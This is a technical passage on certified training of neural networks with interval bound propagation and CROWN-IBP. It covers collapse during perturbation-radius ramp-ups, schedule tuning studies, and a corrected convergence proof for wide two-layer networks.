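At $s = 0$ all logits are equal and the loss is $\log K$ for $K$ classes, or 2.30 for ten. The slope of $L$ there is $-\tfrac{K-1}{K}\,\bar{m}$, where $\bar{m}$ is the average limit over all examples and wrong classes. If $\bar{m}$ is negative, the slope is positive at $s = 0$ and, because $L$ is convex, stays positive for every $s > 0$, so shrinking the outputs always lowers the loss. The lowest loss that rescaling can reach is then $\log K$, at which each input's logits are all equal.

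Warm-up helps because a random network has an average margin near zero, so at any positive radius the average lower bound on its margin is negative. Training on the clean loss first creates a positive margin, and a small radius then removes only part of it.

The clean loss also counteracts shrinking later in training. With the mixed loss, whether shrinking the outputs to zero minimizes the loss depends on the sign of $\kappa\,\bar{m}_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \kappa)\,\bar{m}$ instead of the sign of $\bar{m}$. If the average clean margin is 4 and the average limit is −2, this sum is 1 for $\kappa = 0.5$, so outputs of zero no longer give the lowest loss. For $\kappa = 0.25$ the sum is −0.5, and outputs of zero give the lowest loss again.

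A negative average doesn't make collapse certain, because training may tighten the bounds before the outputs reach zero. A network with three weights shows both outcomes. (This example is a new calculation, not a published one.) Let

$$f(x) = v\,(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2),$$

with one example of the positive class at $(1, 0)$ and one of the negative class at $(-1, 0)$. The second input carries no information, so $w_2$ only makes the network more sensitive. While all three weights are positive, the IBP bound on the margin is the same for both examples:

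$$\underline{m} = v\,\big(w_1 - \epsilon\,(w_1 + w_2)\big).$$

The bound is positive for radii below $w_1/(w_1 + w_2)$. The table shows gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starting from $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 3$ and $v = 1$. The target radius is 0.8. Phases that don't end in collapse stop at a convenient point.

| Training so far | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $v$ | IBP certifies radii below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
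| None | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Radius 0.8 from the start | 1.05 | 2.81 | 0 | None |
| Warm-up at radius 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Warm-up, then 0.8 | 2.26 | 1.98 | 0 | None |
| Warm-up, then 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.35 | 0.70 |
| Warm-up, then 0.5, then 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 2.35 | 0.93 |

In both collapsed runs, $w_1$ rises and $w_2$ falls, as they should, but $v$ reaches zero first. The gradients of both hidden weights are then zero, and moving $v$ in either direction lowers the bound. The loss stays at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, although a certifiable network exists for every radius below 1. The intermediate stage at radius 0.5 prevents this by shrinking $w_2$ while the bound is still close enough to zero to keep $v$ from reaching zero. When the radius then rises to 0.8, the bound briefly turns negative, but training recovers and the loss falls to 0.26.

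The interval bound in this example is exact, so a large radius can cause collapse even without loose bounds. In a deep network, loose bounds inflate the term that contains $\epsilon$ and make collapse more likely. Gowal and colleagues say the main reason to schedule $\epsilon$ carefully is that intermediate bounds explode in larger networks.

The evidence for raising the perturbation radius gradually is experimental. No convergence theorem in the works discussed here explains why this helps, and the arguments above don't prove that it works for real networks.

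### How much the result depends on the schedule

Huan Zhang and colleagues measured this sensitivity in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. They trained 18 architectures on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10, using both IBP and their own method, CROWN-IBP. They varied the ramp-up length from 10 to 60 epochs on MNIST and from 30 to 120 on CIFAR-10. The next table gives certified accuracy under interval bounds for the longest ramp-ups.

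| Dataset, radius and networks | $\kappa$ | IBP: best, median, worst | CROWN-IBP: best, median, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4, ten small | 0 throughout | 83.28%, 81.11%, 62.58% | 84.62%, 81.43%, 75.44% |
| MNIST, 0.4, eight medium | 0 throughout | 84.83%, 83.46%, 81.02% | 87.04%, 86.57%, 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, eight medium | 0 throughout | 27.25%, 26.77%, 26.18% | 29.21%, 28.39%, 27.71% |
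| CIFAR-10, 8/255, eight medium | 1 to 0.5 | 25.16%, 24.41%, 2.07% | 26.52%, 25.31%, 23.34% |

The median results of the two methods are fairly close, but IBP's worst results are sometimes far lower. The network with 2.07% certified accuracy still classified 45.88% of the clean images correctly, so it was not giving every image the same label. The clean loss had kept its ordinary predictions useful, but its interval bounds remained too loose to certify more than a few images.

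Zhang and colleagues found that IBP with $\kappa = 0$ did not converge reliably on all networks when the ramp-up was shorter. But the failed CIFAR-10 network in the table had a long ramp-up and a final $\kappa$ of 0.5, so a large weight on the clean loss doesn't guarantee that the bounds will tighten.

Some of the spread comes from network size rather than instability. In five CROWN-IBP runs on the smallest MNIST network, certified accuracy at radius 0.4 averaged 75.4% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. That network's scores are consistently low, probably because it has too little capacity. Zhang and colleagues also report that IBP results vary with the random initial weights, but Gowal and colleagues obtained consistent results in ten runs of their large MNIST network at radius 0.3. Tuning may explain the difference, since Gowal and colleagues had chosen their schedule for that network.

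A longer schedule doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues trained on MNIST for 200 epochs instead of 100 and raised the radius over 50 epochs instead of about 17. At radius 0.4, CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy rose from 87.16% to 87.94%, but IBP lost about 1 to 2 points at every radius. They also changed the batch size and learning rate, so the longer ramp-up may not be the cause.

### CROWN-IBP: tighter bounds during the ramp-up

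A gradual radius limits the damage from loose bounds, and CROWN-IBP also makes the early bounds tighter. It computes the bound on the margin in four steps:

1. Run ordinary IBP to get a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for the input of every hidden neuron.
2. Enclose each unstable neuron between two lines. The upper line runs from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. The lower line is $z$ if $u > |l|$ and 0 otherwise, where $z$ is the neuron's input.
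3. Start from the margin and substitute these lines backwards through the network. Use a neuron's lower line where its coefficient is positive and its upper line where the coefficient is negative.
4. The result is a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. Take its smallest value on the box.

The small two-input network that IBP could not certify has only one hidden layer, directly after the input, so the interval bounds on that layer are exact. CROWN-IBP therefore gives the same lower bound as full CROWN, 0.5, and certifies the input.

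CROWN-IBP saves time because it needs a backward substitution only for each logit difference, not for every hidden neuron. Its backward pass takes about as much computation as one forward pass per class. Zhang and colleagues report that the linear relaxation method of Wong and colleagues took 8 times as long and used 4 times as much memory on a small MNIST network.

CROWN-IBP then mixes its bound with the interval bound:

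$$\underline{m} = (1 - \beta)\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}.$$

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the resulting loss is still an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. The weight $\beta$ usually falls from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up, and the rest of training uses pure IBP. Zhang and colleagues measured the average difference between the two bounds on one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network. CROWN-IBP's bounds were much tighter at the start of the ramp-up, but the difference shrank to nearly zero as the networks adapted to interval bounds, so switching to pure IBP at the end changes the loss very little.

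They remove the linear bound at large radii because they suspect it regularises the network too strongly. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius of 2/255, they keep $\beta$ at 1 throughout.

On Gowal and colleagues' large network, at a perturbation radius of 8/255, the best CROWN-IBP setting certified 33.06% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 29.19% for the best IBP setting. Gowal and colleagues had published a higher IBP result of 31.56%, but they told Zhang and colleagues that it required an additional adversarial training loss. Without that loss, IBP certified 26.48%.

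The backward pass takes too much computation when there are many classes. Loss fusion, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids this problem by bounding the loss directly. For the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, it cuts the number of linear functions in the backward pass from 199 to 1, although the forward passes take as much computation as before. Loss fusion may reduce accuracy, since Kaulen and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP generally did better on CIFAR-10 without it.

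### What systematic tuning found

For a long time, researchers chose these settings by hand. After Shi and colleagues' improved initialisation and regularisers made short schedules possible, many studies used at most one warm-up epoch and dropped the gradual changes in $\kappa$ and $\beta$. The CTBENCH benchmark replaced manual tuning with a grid search of up to 250 settings per case and chose among them by certified accuracy.

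Kaulen and colleagues searched more widely. They allowed up to five warm-up epochs, restored the transitions in $\kappa$ and $\beta$, and tuned all settings together in 300 training runs for each method and benchmark. They looked for the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy rather than a single best configuration. The table compares selected results with those of CTBENCH, listing clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second. Both studies used complete verifiers with a time limit.

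| Method | Dataset and radius | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49%, 55.99% | 69.18%, 55.99% |
| IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51%, 35.28% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
| IBP | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77%, 19.82% | 32.12%, 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.60%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
| CROWN-IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.25%, 32.59% | 52.47%, 34.41% |
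| CROWN-IBP | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 28.44%, 22.14% | 30.82%, 22.20% |

Most of the gains are in clean accuracy. To find their causes, Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in results each setting accounts for.

**The clean weight $\kappa$** was among the most important settings for both methods on every benchmark, and the better IBP runs often had a larger $\kappa$. Zhang and colleagues had already found that its final value matters more than its initial one. In their CROWN-IBP runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, raising $\kappa_{\text{end}}$ from 0 to 0.5 increased clean accuracy from 44.73% to 54.53% and lowered certified accuracy from 32.24% to 30.45%. They recommend decreasing $\kappa$ from 1 to 0 as a safe starting point.

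**No single phase length** is best in every setting. IBP often did better with longer phases. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, extra warm-up epochs also improved MTL-IBP, which mixes the IBP loss with an adversarial loss. For SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example, a longer ramp-up worked better on CIFAR-10 and a shorter one on Tiny ImageNet.

The final value of $\beta$ strongly affected CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. High values worked best at 2/255, while values near zero were essential at 8/255. These results agree with the values Zhang and colleagues had chosen without tuning.

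**A training radius above the target** often raises certified accuracy. This is sound because the larger box contains the smaller one, so a network certified at the larger radius is also certified at the target. Gowal and colleagues found that it helps networks generalise. Their best MNIST networks for radii 0.1 and 0.3 were trained at 0.2 and 0.4, and on CIFAR-10 they used a radius 10% above the target. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit on MNIST to less overfitting at small radii, and report that penalising the absolute size of the weights also helps. In Kaulen and colleagues' IBP runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, the training radius had a large influence, and larger values gave higher certified accuracy.

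These findings don't show the effect of any one setting on its own, because the search changed all of them together. Selecting settings on the test set also inflated the results. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a validation set taken from the training data, the test results were nearly always worse. The table therefore probably overstates the gains, although CTBENCH's results have the same bias.

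### Telling failed runs apart

The loss can rise during the ramp-up even if the network is improving, because a larger radius makes the task harder, so a rising loss doesn't reliably indicate failure. Clean accuracy, certified accuracy at the target radius, the width of the logit intervals and the size of the weights are more informative. The signs in the table come partly from the calculations above and partly from published runs, and none of the works discussed here tests them as a formal diagnosis.

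| Measurement | Collapsed | Unstable | Over-regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Equal to the share of one class | Often well above chance | Above chance, but low even on the training set |
| Certified accuracy | Equal to clean accuracy | Near zero, or very different between similar runs | Well above zero, but falls as the radius grows |
| IBP loss at full radius | Constant at about $\log K$ | High or erratic | Steady, below $\log K$ |
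| Logit intervals | Almost no width | Very wide | Narrow |
| Weights | Almost no change | No typical pattern | Stop growing or shrink during the ramp-up |

Collapse is easy to miss if the log records only how tight the bounds are, because a constant network has perfectly tight bounds. IBP certifies every example of the class that the network always predicts, so standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 are both exactly 10%. More training at the same radius is unlikely to help because the gradients have almost vanished. It is better to restart from a checkpoint saved before the collapse, with a slower ramp-up or a larger $\kappa$.

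The CIFAR-10 network with 45.88% clean and 2.07% certified accuracy came from an unstable run. Its ordinary predictions are useful, so the remedy has to improve the bounds. The best-supported option is to use CROWN-IBP's tighter bounds during the ramp-up, since the worst of the same eight architectures then reached 23.34% certified accuracy. A larger $\kappa$ could worsen the problem, because training would then do less to tighten the bounds.

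Zhang and colleagues show excessive regularisation in a four-layer MNIST network they trained with the method of Wong and colleagues. They raised the radius from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs and tracked the largest sum of absolute weights for any neuron in the second layer, which bounds how much that layer can widen an interval. This sum did not grow, and from about epoch 40, at radius 0.2, it began to shrink. Certified accuracy started to fall at about the same time. Under CROWN-IBP, the sum kept growing and certified accuracy did not drop significantly. They conjecture that the linear relaxation had forced the weights to be too small, which left the network with too little capacity.

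Slowing the ramp-up is unlikely to fix such a run, because the restriction still applies at the full radius. A larger $\kappa_{\text{end}}$, a training radius closer to the target, a wider network or weaker penalties may help. On Tiny ImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues obtained strictly better trade-offs with CROWN-IBP when they gave Shi and colleagues' regularisers less weight than earlier work had.

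## Under what conditions does training provably reach zero certified error?

IBP training provably reaches a point where it certifies every training example if the network has one very wide hidden layer and the perturbation radius is extremely small. Wang and colleagues presented this result in the first convergence analysis of IBP training. Their published formulas contain errors and one step of their proof fails, but the conclusion can still be proved with a different argument under stricter conditions.

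### The setting

The theorem concerns the two-layer network whose supporting neurons switch off at large radii:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_r \cdot x).$$

As before, the $m$ hidden neurons start with random Gaussian weights $w_r$, and the output weights $a_r$ stay fixed. The training set has $n$ examples, each with $d$ inputs and a label $y_i = \pm 1$.

Let $\underline{u}_i$ be the IBP lower bound on the margin $y_i f(x_i)$. The loss is the sum of the logistic losses at these bounds,

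$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big(1 + e^{-\underline{u}_i}\big),$$

without any clean loss. The radius $\epsilon$ stays fixed from the start, so the theorem doesn't cover a ramp-up. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Wang and colleagues make two assumptions about the data. The first is that every input coordinate lies between $\epsilon$ and 1 and every input has a Euclidean length of at least some $\xi > 0$. Rescaling the data can ensure this. The second is that no point in one example's box is parallel to (a multiple of) a point in another's. For images, this means that no image in one box is a dimmed copy of an image in another.

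That assumption is necessary for examples of opposite classes because networks of this form have no biases. Multiplying an input by a positive number therefore multiplies the output by the same number, so an image and its dimmed copy always get the same class. If the two lie in boxes with different labels, the network must misclassify one of them. For examples of the same class, the assumption is needed only for the proof.

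### The Gram matrix argument for ordinary training

The proof builds on a result for the same network without perturbations. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied squared loss and inputs of length 1. The loss is not convex in the weights, so they tracked the $n$ outputs $u_i = f(x_i)$ instead. Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives

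$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} H_{ij}\,(y_j - u_j), \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{m} \times (\text{number of neurons on for both } x_i \text{ and } x_j).$$

$H$ is the Gram matrix. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the inner product of the gradients of outputs $i$ and $j$, so it measures how much a training step on example $j$ changes the output on example $i$. The squared error $E = \sum_i (y_i - u_i)^2$ then obeys

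$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -2\,(y - u)^\top H\,(y - u) \;\le\; -2\,\lambda_{\min}(H)\,E,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(H)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. As long as it stays above a fixed positive number, the error falls exponentially.

At the start of training, $H$ is close to its average over random weights, $H^\infty$, if the network is wide. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $H^\infty$. Du and colleagues proved that it is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. For inputs of length 1, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the entries in closed form:

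$$H^\infty_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j\,\big(\pi - \arccos(x_i \cdot x_j)\big)}{2\pi}.$$

With only two examples, the diagonal entries are 0.5 and $\lambda_0$ is 0.5 minus the size of the off-diagonal entry. It shrinks quickly as the inputs become more alike:

| Angle between the inputs | Off-diagonal entry | $\lambda_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 |
| 60° | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 10° | 0.465 | 0.035 |
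| 1° | 0.497 | 0.003 |

The last step is to show that $H$ hardly changes during training. $H$ depends on the weights only through which neurons are on, and a neuron switches only if its weights move far enough. The factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ in the network makes each neuron's gradient small. Since the error falls exponentially, the total distance a neuron travels is finite and proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$. In a wide network few neurons switch, so the smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$ and $E$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0 t}$ throughout training. The proof by Du and colleagues requires a width of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4 \delta^3)$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the random starting weights are unsuitable. This width doesn't depend on how small the final error has to be.

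### Why proofs for adversarial training don't settle the matter

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, describe an attack as a function that takes the current weights and an input and returns a point in the allowed set. This function may jump abruptly as the weights change, so the loss under attack may be discontinuous in the weights. Their proof therefore holds the returned points fixed during each training step. Near its starting weights, a wide network is almost linear in the weights for any fixed input, so training can be analyzed as a nearly linear problem whose inputs are changed adversarially at every step. Online learning, a branch of learning theory, has tools for such problems.

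The result is that, at some step, the loss under the attack comes within a chosen tolerance $\tau$ of the lowest worst-case loss that any network in a neighbourhood of the starting weights achieves. For deep ReLU networks, the required width grows as $1/\tau^7$, and the proof requires pulling the weights back into the neighbourhood after every step. For two-layer networks with a smooth activation, Gao and colleagues do not need this correction.

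A separate theorem shows that a robust network exists near a wide two-layer network if the limiting kernel, an infinitely wide version of the network near its initialization, can fit the data robustly. Together, the two results imply that adversarial training reaches a small loss. The guarantee covers only the attack used in training, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the existence result in general depends exponentially on the number of inputs. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) addresses this weakness, described in its subtitle as "the curse of dimensionality". According to Wang and colleagues, both works show that the robust loss can come close to zero and that the attack is then nearly optimal.

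Robustness also needs larger models. Gao and colleagues measure a model class by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. A class needs a VC dimension of order $nd$ to fit any $n$ well-separated examples robustly against changes of limited Euclidean length, while order $n \log n$ is enough to fit the unperturbed examples.

Wang and colleagues argue that none of this applies to IBP, because these proofs need a concrete perturbed input and IBP doesn't supply one. Consider two supporting neurons with weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The first has its lowest value at $x - (\epsilon, \epsilon)$ and the second at $x - (\epsilon, -\epsilon)$. IBP uses both lowest values at once, so each neuron in effect receives its own input:

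$$x_i - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_r) \text{ if it supports the correct class}, \qquad x_i + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_r) \text{ if it opposes it}.$$

Gao and colleagues, however, say their comparison result can be extended to certified training. The two positions may be compatible. Even if the opponent could choose a separate input for every neuron in the two-layer network, the bound would still be nearly linear in the weights for any fixed choice of inputs. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that training would approach the lowest IBP loss in the neighbourhood.

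But that lowest loss may be high, as a calculation not taken from either paper suggests. At random weights, the average IBP bound on the margin is about $-0.4\,d\,\epsilon\sqrt{m}$, by the same halving rule that governs interval widths at initialisation. If all the hidden weights together move a Euclidean distance $\rho$, the bound rises by at most $(1 + \epsilon)\sqrt{d}\,\rho$. In the two-layer theorem of Gao and colleagues, $\rho$ stays fixed as the width grows. For any fixed $\epsilon > 0$, a sufficiently wide network therefore has no certifiable network within distance $\rho$, and the existence result doesn't carry over.

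### The Gram matrix of the certified margins

Wang and colleagues apply the argument of Du and colleagues to the certified margins $\underline{u}_i$. For neuron $r$ and example $i$, let $g_{ir}$ be the neuron's own input from the formulas above if the relevant bound is positive, and zero otherwise. A supporting neuron counts as on if its lower bound is positive, and an opposing neuron counts as on if its upper bound is positive. The margins then change according to

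$$\frac{d\underline{u}_i}{dt} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} H_{ij}\,p_j, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{y_i y_j}{m} \sum_{r=1}^{m} g_{ir} \cdot g_{jr}, \qquad p_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\underline{u}_j}}.$$

The factor $p_j$ is the slope of the logistic loss. It is near 1 for a badly failing example, exactly ½ at a margin of zero, and near 0 for an example with a large certified margin.

Multiplying out the inner product produces the new terms. Write $s$ for $\mathrm{sign}(w_r)$. If the neuron is on for two examples of different classes, and it supports $x_i$ and opposes $x_j$, then

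$$g_{ir} \cdot g_{jr} = x_i \cdot x_j + \epsilon\,(x_i - x_j) \cdot s - \epsilon^2 d.$$

When the neuron supports two examples of the same class, the product is $x_i \cdot x_j - \epsilon\,(x_i + x_j) \cdot s + \epsilon^2 d$. If the neuron opposes both, the middle term changes sign.

For example, take $x_i = (0.8, 0.4)$ in the positive class, $x_j = (0.3, 0.9)$ in the negative class, a radius of 0.1, and a neuron with $a_r = 1$ and weights $(1, -0.25)$. The neuron supports $x_i$ with a lower bound of 0.575 and opposes $x_j$ with an upper bound of 0.2. Both bounds are positive, so it is on for both examples. The three terms are 0.60, 0.10 and −0.02, which add up to 0.68. Since $y_i y_j = -1$, the neuron contributes $-0.68/m$ to $H_{ij}$, so raising the margin of one example through this neuron lowers the margin of the other. The perturbation strengthens this conflict by raising the sum from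 0.60 to 0.68.

### Few neurons switch while the weights stay close

Suppose every neuron's weight vector stays within Euclidean distance $R$ of its initial value. The quantity that determines whether a neuron is on, $w \cdot x_i \pm \epsilon\|w\|_1$, then changes by at most $(1 + \epsilon)\sqrt{d}\,R$. Only a neuron that started within this distance of its switching point can switch.

For ordinary training, it is easy to bound the chance of such a start, because $w \cdot x_i$ is a Gaussian number with a standard deviation of at least $\xi$ and seldom falls very close to zero. The extra term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ is not Gaussian. Wang and colleagues therefore require two things: that $w \cdot x_i$ is at least $2(1 + \epsilon)\sqrt{d}\,R$ away from zero, and that $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ is at most half of that distance. If both hold, the neuron can't switch. They bound the chance that either fails by

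$$\frac{6\,(1 + \epsilon)\sqrt{d}\,R}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\xi}.$$

The bound on $\|w\|_1$ relies on a tail bound that is too strong. The usual way to keep the sum of $d$ absolute weights below a limit $T$ is to keep each weight below $T/d$, which fails with probability at most $2d\,e^{-T^2/(2d^2)}$. The paper has $2d\,e^{-2T^2}$ instead. As a result, its condition on $\epsilon$ lets $T$ grow only with the logarithm of $1/R$, although the sum is typically about $0.8d$. The step works only if $\epsilon$ is at most of order $R/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithms, rather than $\sqrt{d}\,R$. This error doesn't affect the theorem because a later step requires an even smaller $\epsilon$.

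If few neurons switch, $H$ changes little. Wang and colleagues bound the expected change of each entry, add up all $n^2$ entries, and apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its average with a probability of at most $\delta$. The total change stays below $\lambda_0/4$ if

$$R = \frac{c\,\delta\,\lambda_0}{d^{1.5} n^2}, \qquad c = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\xi}{384}.$$

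This bound omits the effect of individual weights crossing zero, which can happen even if a neuron stays on. A crossing changes $\mathrm{sign}(w_r)$, which appears in the $\epsilon$ term of $H$. By a direct estimate, these crossings change each entry by at most about $3.2\,\epsilon d R$ in expectation, while the existing bound is at least $4.8\,d R$. Including them therefore changes only the constant $c$.

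### The smallest eigenvalue starts out positive

The argument also needs $\lambda_0 > 0$ for the new Gram matrix. The reasoning of Du and colleagues relies on the jump in a ReLU's gradient when the neuron switches. If no two inputs are parallel, some weights put a neuron exactly at its switching point for $x_i$ but not for any other example. Moving the weights slightly across this point changes the gradient for $x_i$ abruptly and leaves the other gradients unchanged. No weighted sum of the other gradients can cancel the jump, so the gradients are linearly independent and the smallest eigenvalue is positive.

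Wang and colleagues apply this result to the points $x_i \pm \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_r)$, but it only covers points that stay fixed as the weights change, and these move whenever a weight changes sign. An argument that isn't in the paper closes the gap. In any region of weight space where every weight keeps the same sign, the points are fixed, and the assumption about the boxes guarantees that no two of them are parallel. For each example with at least two inputs, some region of this kind contains weights at which an opposing neuron is about to switch for that example alone. The jump argument then works inside that region, so $\lambda_0$ is positive, as claimed.

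For a wide network, the starting matrix $H$ is close to $H^\infty$, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least $\tfrac{3}{4}\lambda_0$. Wang and colleagues take the required width, of order $(n^2/\lambda_0^2) \log(n/\delta)$, from Du and colleagues. That width assumes the entries of the matrix are at most 1, but here they can reach $(1 + \epsilon)^2 d$, which adds a factor of $d^2$. Omitting this factor does not affect the theorem, because its final width requirement is far larger. Training changes $H$, but its smallest eigenvalue remains at least $\lambda_0/2$ as long as every neuron stays within $R$ of its start.

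### How fast the loss falls

While the eigenvalue bound holds, the loss obeys

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\sum_{i,j} p_i\, H_{ij}\, p_j \;\le\; -\frac{\lambda_0}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^2.$$

Wang and colleagues adapt the next step from Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, who proved convergence for ordinary training at any depth. They replace $p_i^2$ with $p_i$ and conclude that the loss falls exponentially. Their lemma and its proof disagree on the details:

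$$\text{lemma: } L(t) \le e^{2L(0)} L(0)\, e^{-\lambda_0 t/2}, \qquad \text{proof: } L(t) \le e^{L(0)} L(0)\, e^{-\lambda_0 t/4}.$$

This mismatch is harmless by itself, because the training time required later satisfies both versions. The replacement is the serious error, because $p_i$ is less than 1, so its square is smaller than $p_i$ and the inequality goes in the wrong direction.

Both bounds fail for a single training example with $\lambda_0 = 1$, $H$ fixed at 1, and a margin that starts at zero. The margin then satisfies $du/dt = 1/(1 + e^u)$, so $u + e^u = 1 + t$. At time 20 the loss is 0.054, but the lemma's bound is 0.0001 and the bound in its proof is 0.009. For large $t$ the loss is about $1/t$. More generally, $p_i$ is at most the loss on example $i$, so $dL/dt \ge -\lambda_{\max}(H)\,L^2$. With this loss and a bounded Gram matrix, the total loss therefore cannot shrink faster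 than a constant divided by $t$.

The theorem needs much less than exponential decay. If IBP doesn't certify example $i$, then $\underline{u}_i \le 0$ and $p_i \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$. So while at least one example lacks a certificate,

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \;\le\; -\frac{\lambda_0}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{4} = -\frac{\lambda_0}{8}.$$

The loss can't become negative, so there must be a moment no later than time $8L(0)/\lambda_0$ when IBP certifies all the examples at once. This argument replaces the faulty step in the published proof. That proof requires a time of $\tfrac{4}{\lambda_0}\big(L(0) + \log(L(0)/\log 2)\big)$, so the repair changes only the constant factor and removes a logarithmic term.

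### Why width can't compensate for a large radius

The eigenvalue bound holds only while the weights stay close to their start, so training has a limited time to finish. Each example pulls a neuron with a force of at most $(1 + \epsilon)\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{m}$. All $n$ examples together can move it a distance of $R$ no sooner than

$$t_{\text{available}} = \frac{R\sqrt{m}}{(1 + \epsilon)\,n\sqrt{d}}.$$

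Wang and colleagues bound the speed by $n/\sqrt{m}$, without the factor $(1 + \epsilon)\sqrt{d}$. That would be correct for perturbed inputs of length at most 1, but their assumptions allow inputs as long as $\sqrt{d}$. Including this factor raises the powers of $d$ in the theorem.

The time that training needs depends on the starting loss. With a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, this loss is at most of order

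$$L(0) \;\lesssim\; \frac{n\,d\,\epsilon\sqrt{m}}{\delta} + \frac{n\sqrt{d}}{\delta}.$$

The first term comes from the intervals. It reflects a real effect and not only a weakness of the proof, because the average certified margin starts at about $-0.4\,d\,\epsilon\sqrt{m}$. The second term comes from the random outputs on the unperturbed inputs. The paper has $n/\delta$ here, which again treats the input length as a constant.

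Training succeeds if $8L(0)/\lambda_0$ is less than $t_{\text{available}}$. For $\epsilon = 0$, the time needed doesn't depend on the width and the time available grows as $\sqrt{m}$, so a wide enough network always succeeds. For $\epsilon > 0$, both grow as $\sqrt{m}$. Doubling the width gives every neuron more time but also gives training more loss to remove, in the same proportion. The radius must therefore be small enough that the available time grows faster than the needed time. Inserting $R$ and leaving out constants gives the condition

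$$\epsilon < \frac{\delta^2 \lambda_0^2}{d^3 n^4}.$$

If it holds, some finite width is enough.

Any proof that keeps each neuron within $R$ of its initial weights needs a cap on $\epsilon$. Moving every neuron by $R$ raises a certified margin by at most $(1 + \epsilon)\sqrt{d}\,R\sqrt{m}$. In a very wide network, that can offset an initial margin of $-0.4\,d\,\epsilon\sqrt{m}$ only if $\epsilon$ is below about $2.5R/\sqrt{d}$. With the value of $R$ above, this limit is of order $\delta\lambda_0/(d^2 n^2)$. Better estimates might therefore raise the theorem's cap considerably, but removing it would require a proof that allows the weights to move further or uses a different initialization.

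Wang and colleagues point out that for larger radii their analysis gives no guarantee, however wide the network is, unlike the analysis of ordinary training. They see this as a possible limitation of IBP training itself, but their theorem doesn't show that training fails at those radii.

### The published formulas and the corrected ones

The published theorem doesn't match the paper's derivation. The table leaves out the additional condition on $\epsilon$ from the switching step, as well as constants, including those in front of the $\epsilon$ terms.

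| Version | Cap on $\epsilon$ | Required width $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem as published | $\dfrac{\delta^2\lambda_0^2}{d^{2.5} n^3}$ | $\left(\dfrac{\delta\lambda_0\, n^4 d^{1.5}}{\delta^2\lambda_0^2 + n^4 d^{2.5}\,\epsilon}\right)^2$ |
| End of the proof, Section 4.3 | $\dfrac{\delta^2\lambda_0^2}{d^{2.5} n^3}$ | $\left(\dfrac{\delta\lambda_0\, n^4 d^{1.5}}{\delta^2\lambda_0^2 - n^4 d^{2.5}\,\epsilon}\right)^2$ |
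| Solution of the paper's equation 14 | $\dfrac{\delta^2\lambda_0^2}{d^{2.5} n^4}$ | $\left(\dfrac{n^4 d^{1.5}}{\delta^2\lambda_0^2 - n^4 d^{2.5}\,\epsilon}\right)^2$ |
| Equation 14 with input lengths included | $\dfrac{\delta^2\lambda_0^2}{d^{3} n^4}$ | $\left(\dfrac{n^4 d^{2.5}}{\delta^2\lambda_0^2 - n^4 d^{3}\,\epsilon}\right)^2$ |

The plus sign in the published theorem is probably a misprint for a minus. With the plus, a larger radius would require a narrower network, and the width would never become infinite, whereas Wang and colleagues remark that larger radii need wider networks. The minus agrees with that remark, since it makes the required width grow with $\epsilon$ and become infinite at the cap. Their conference poster also has the minus sign.

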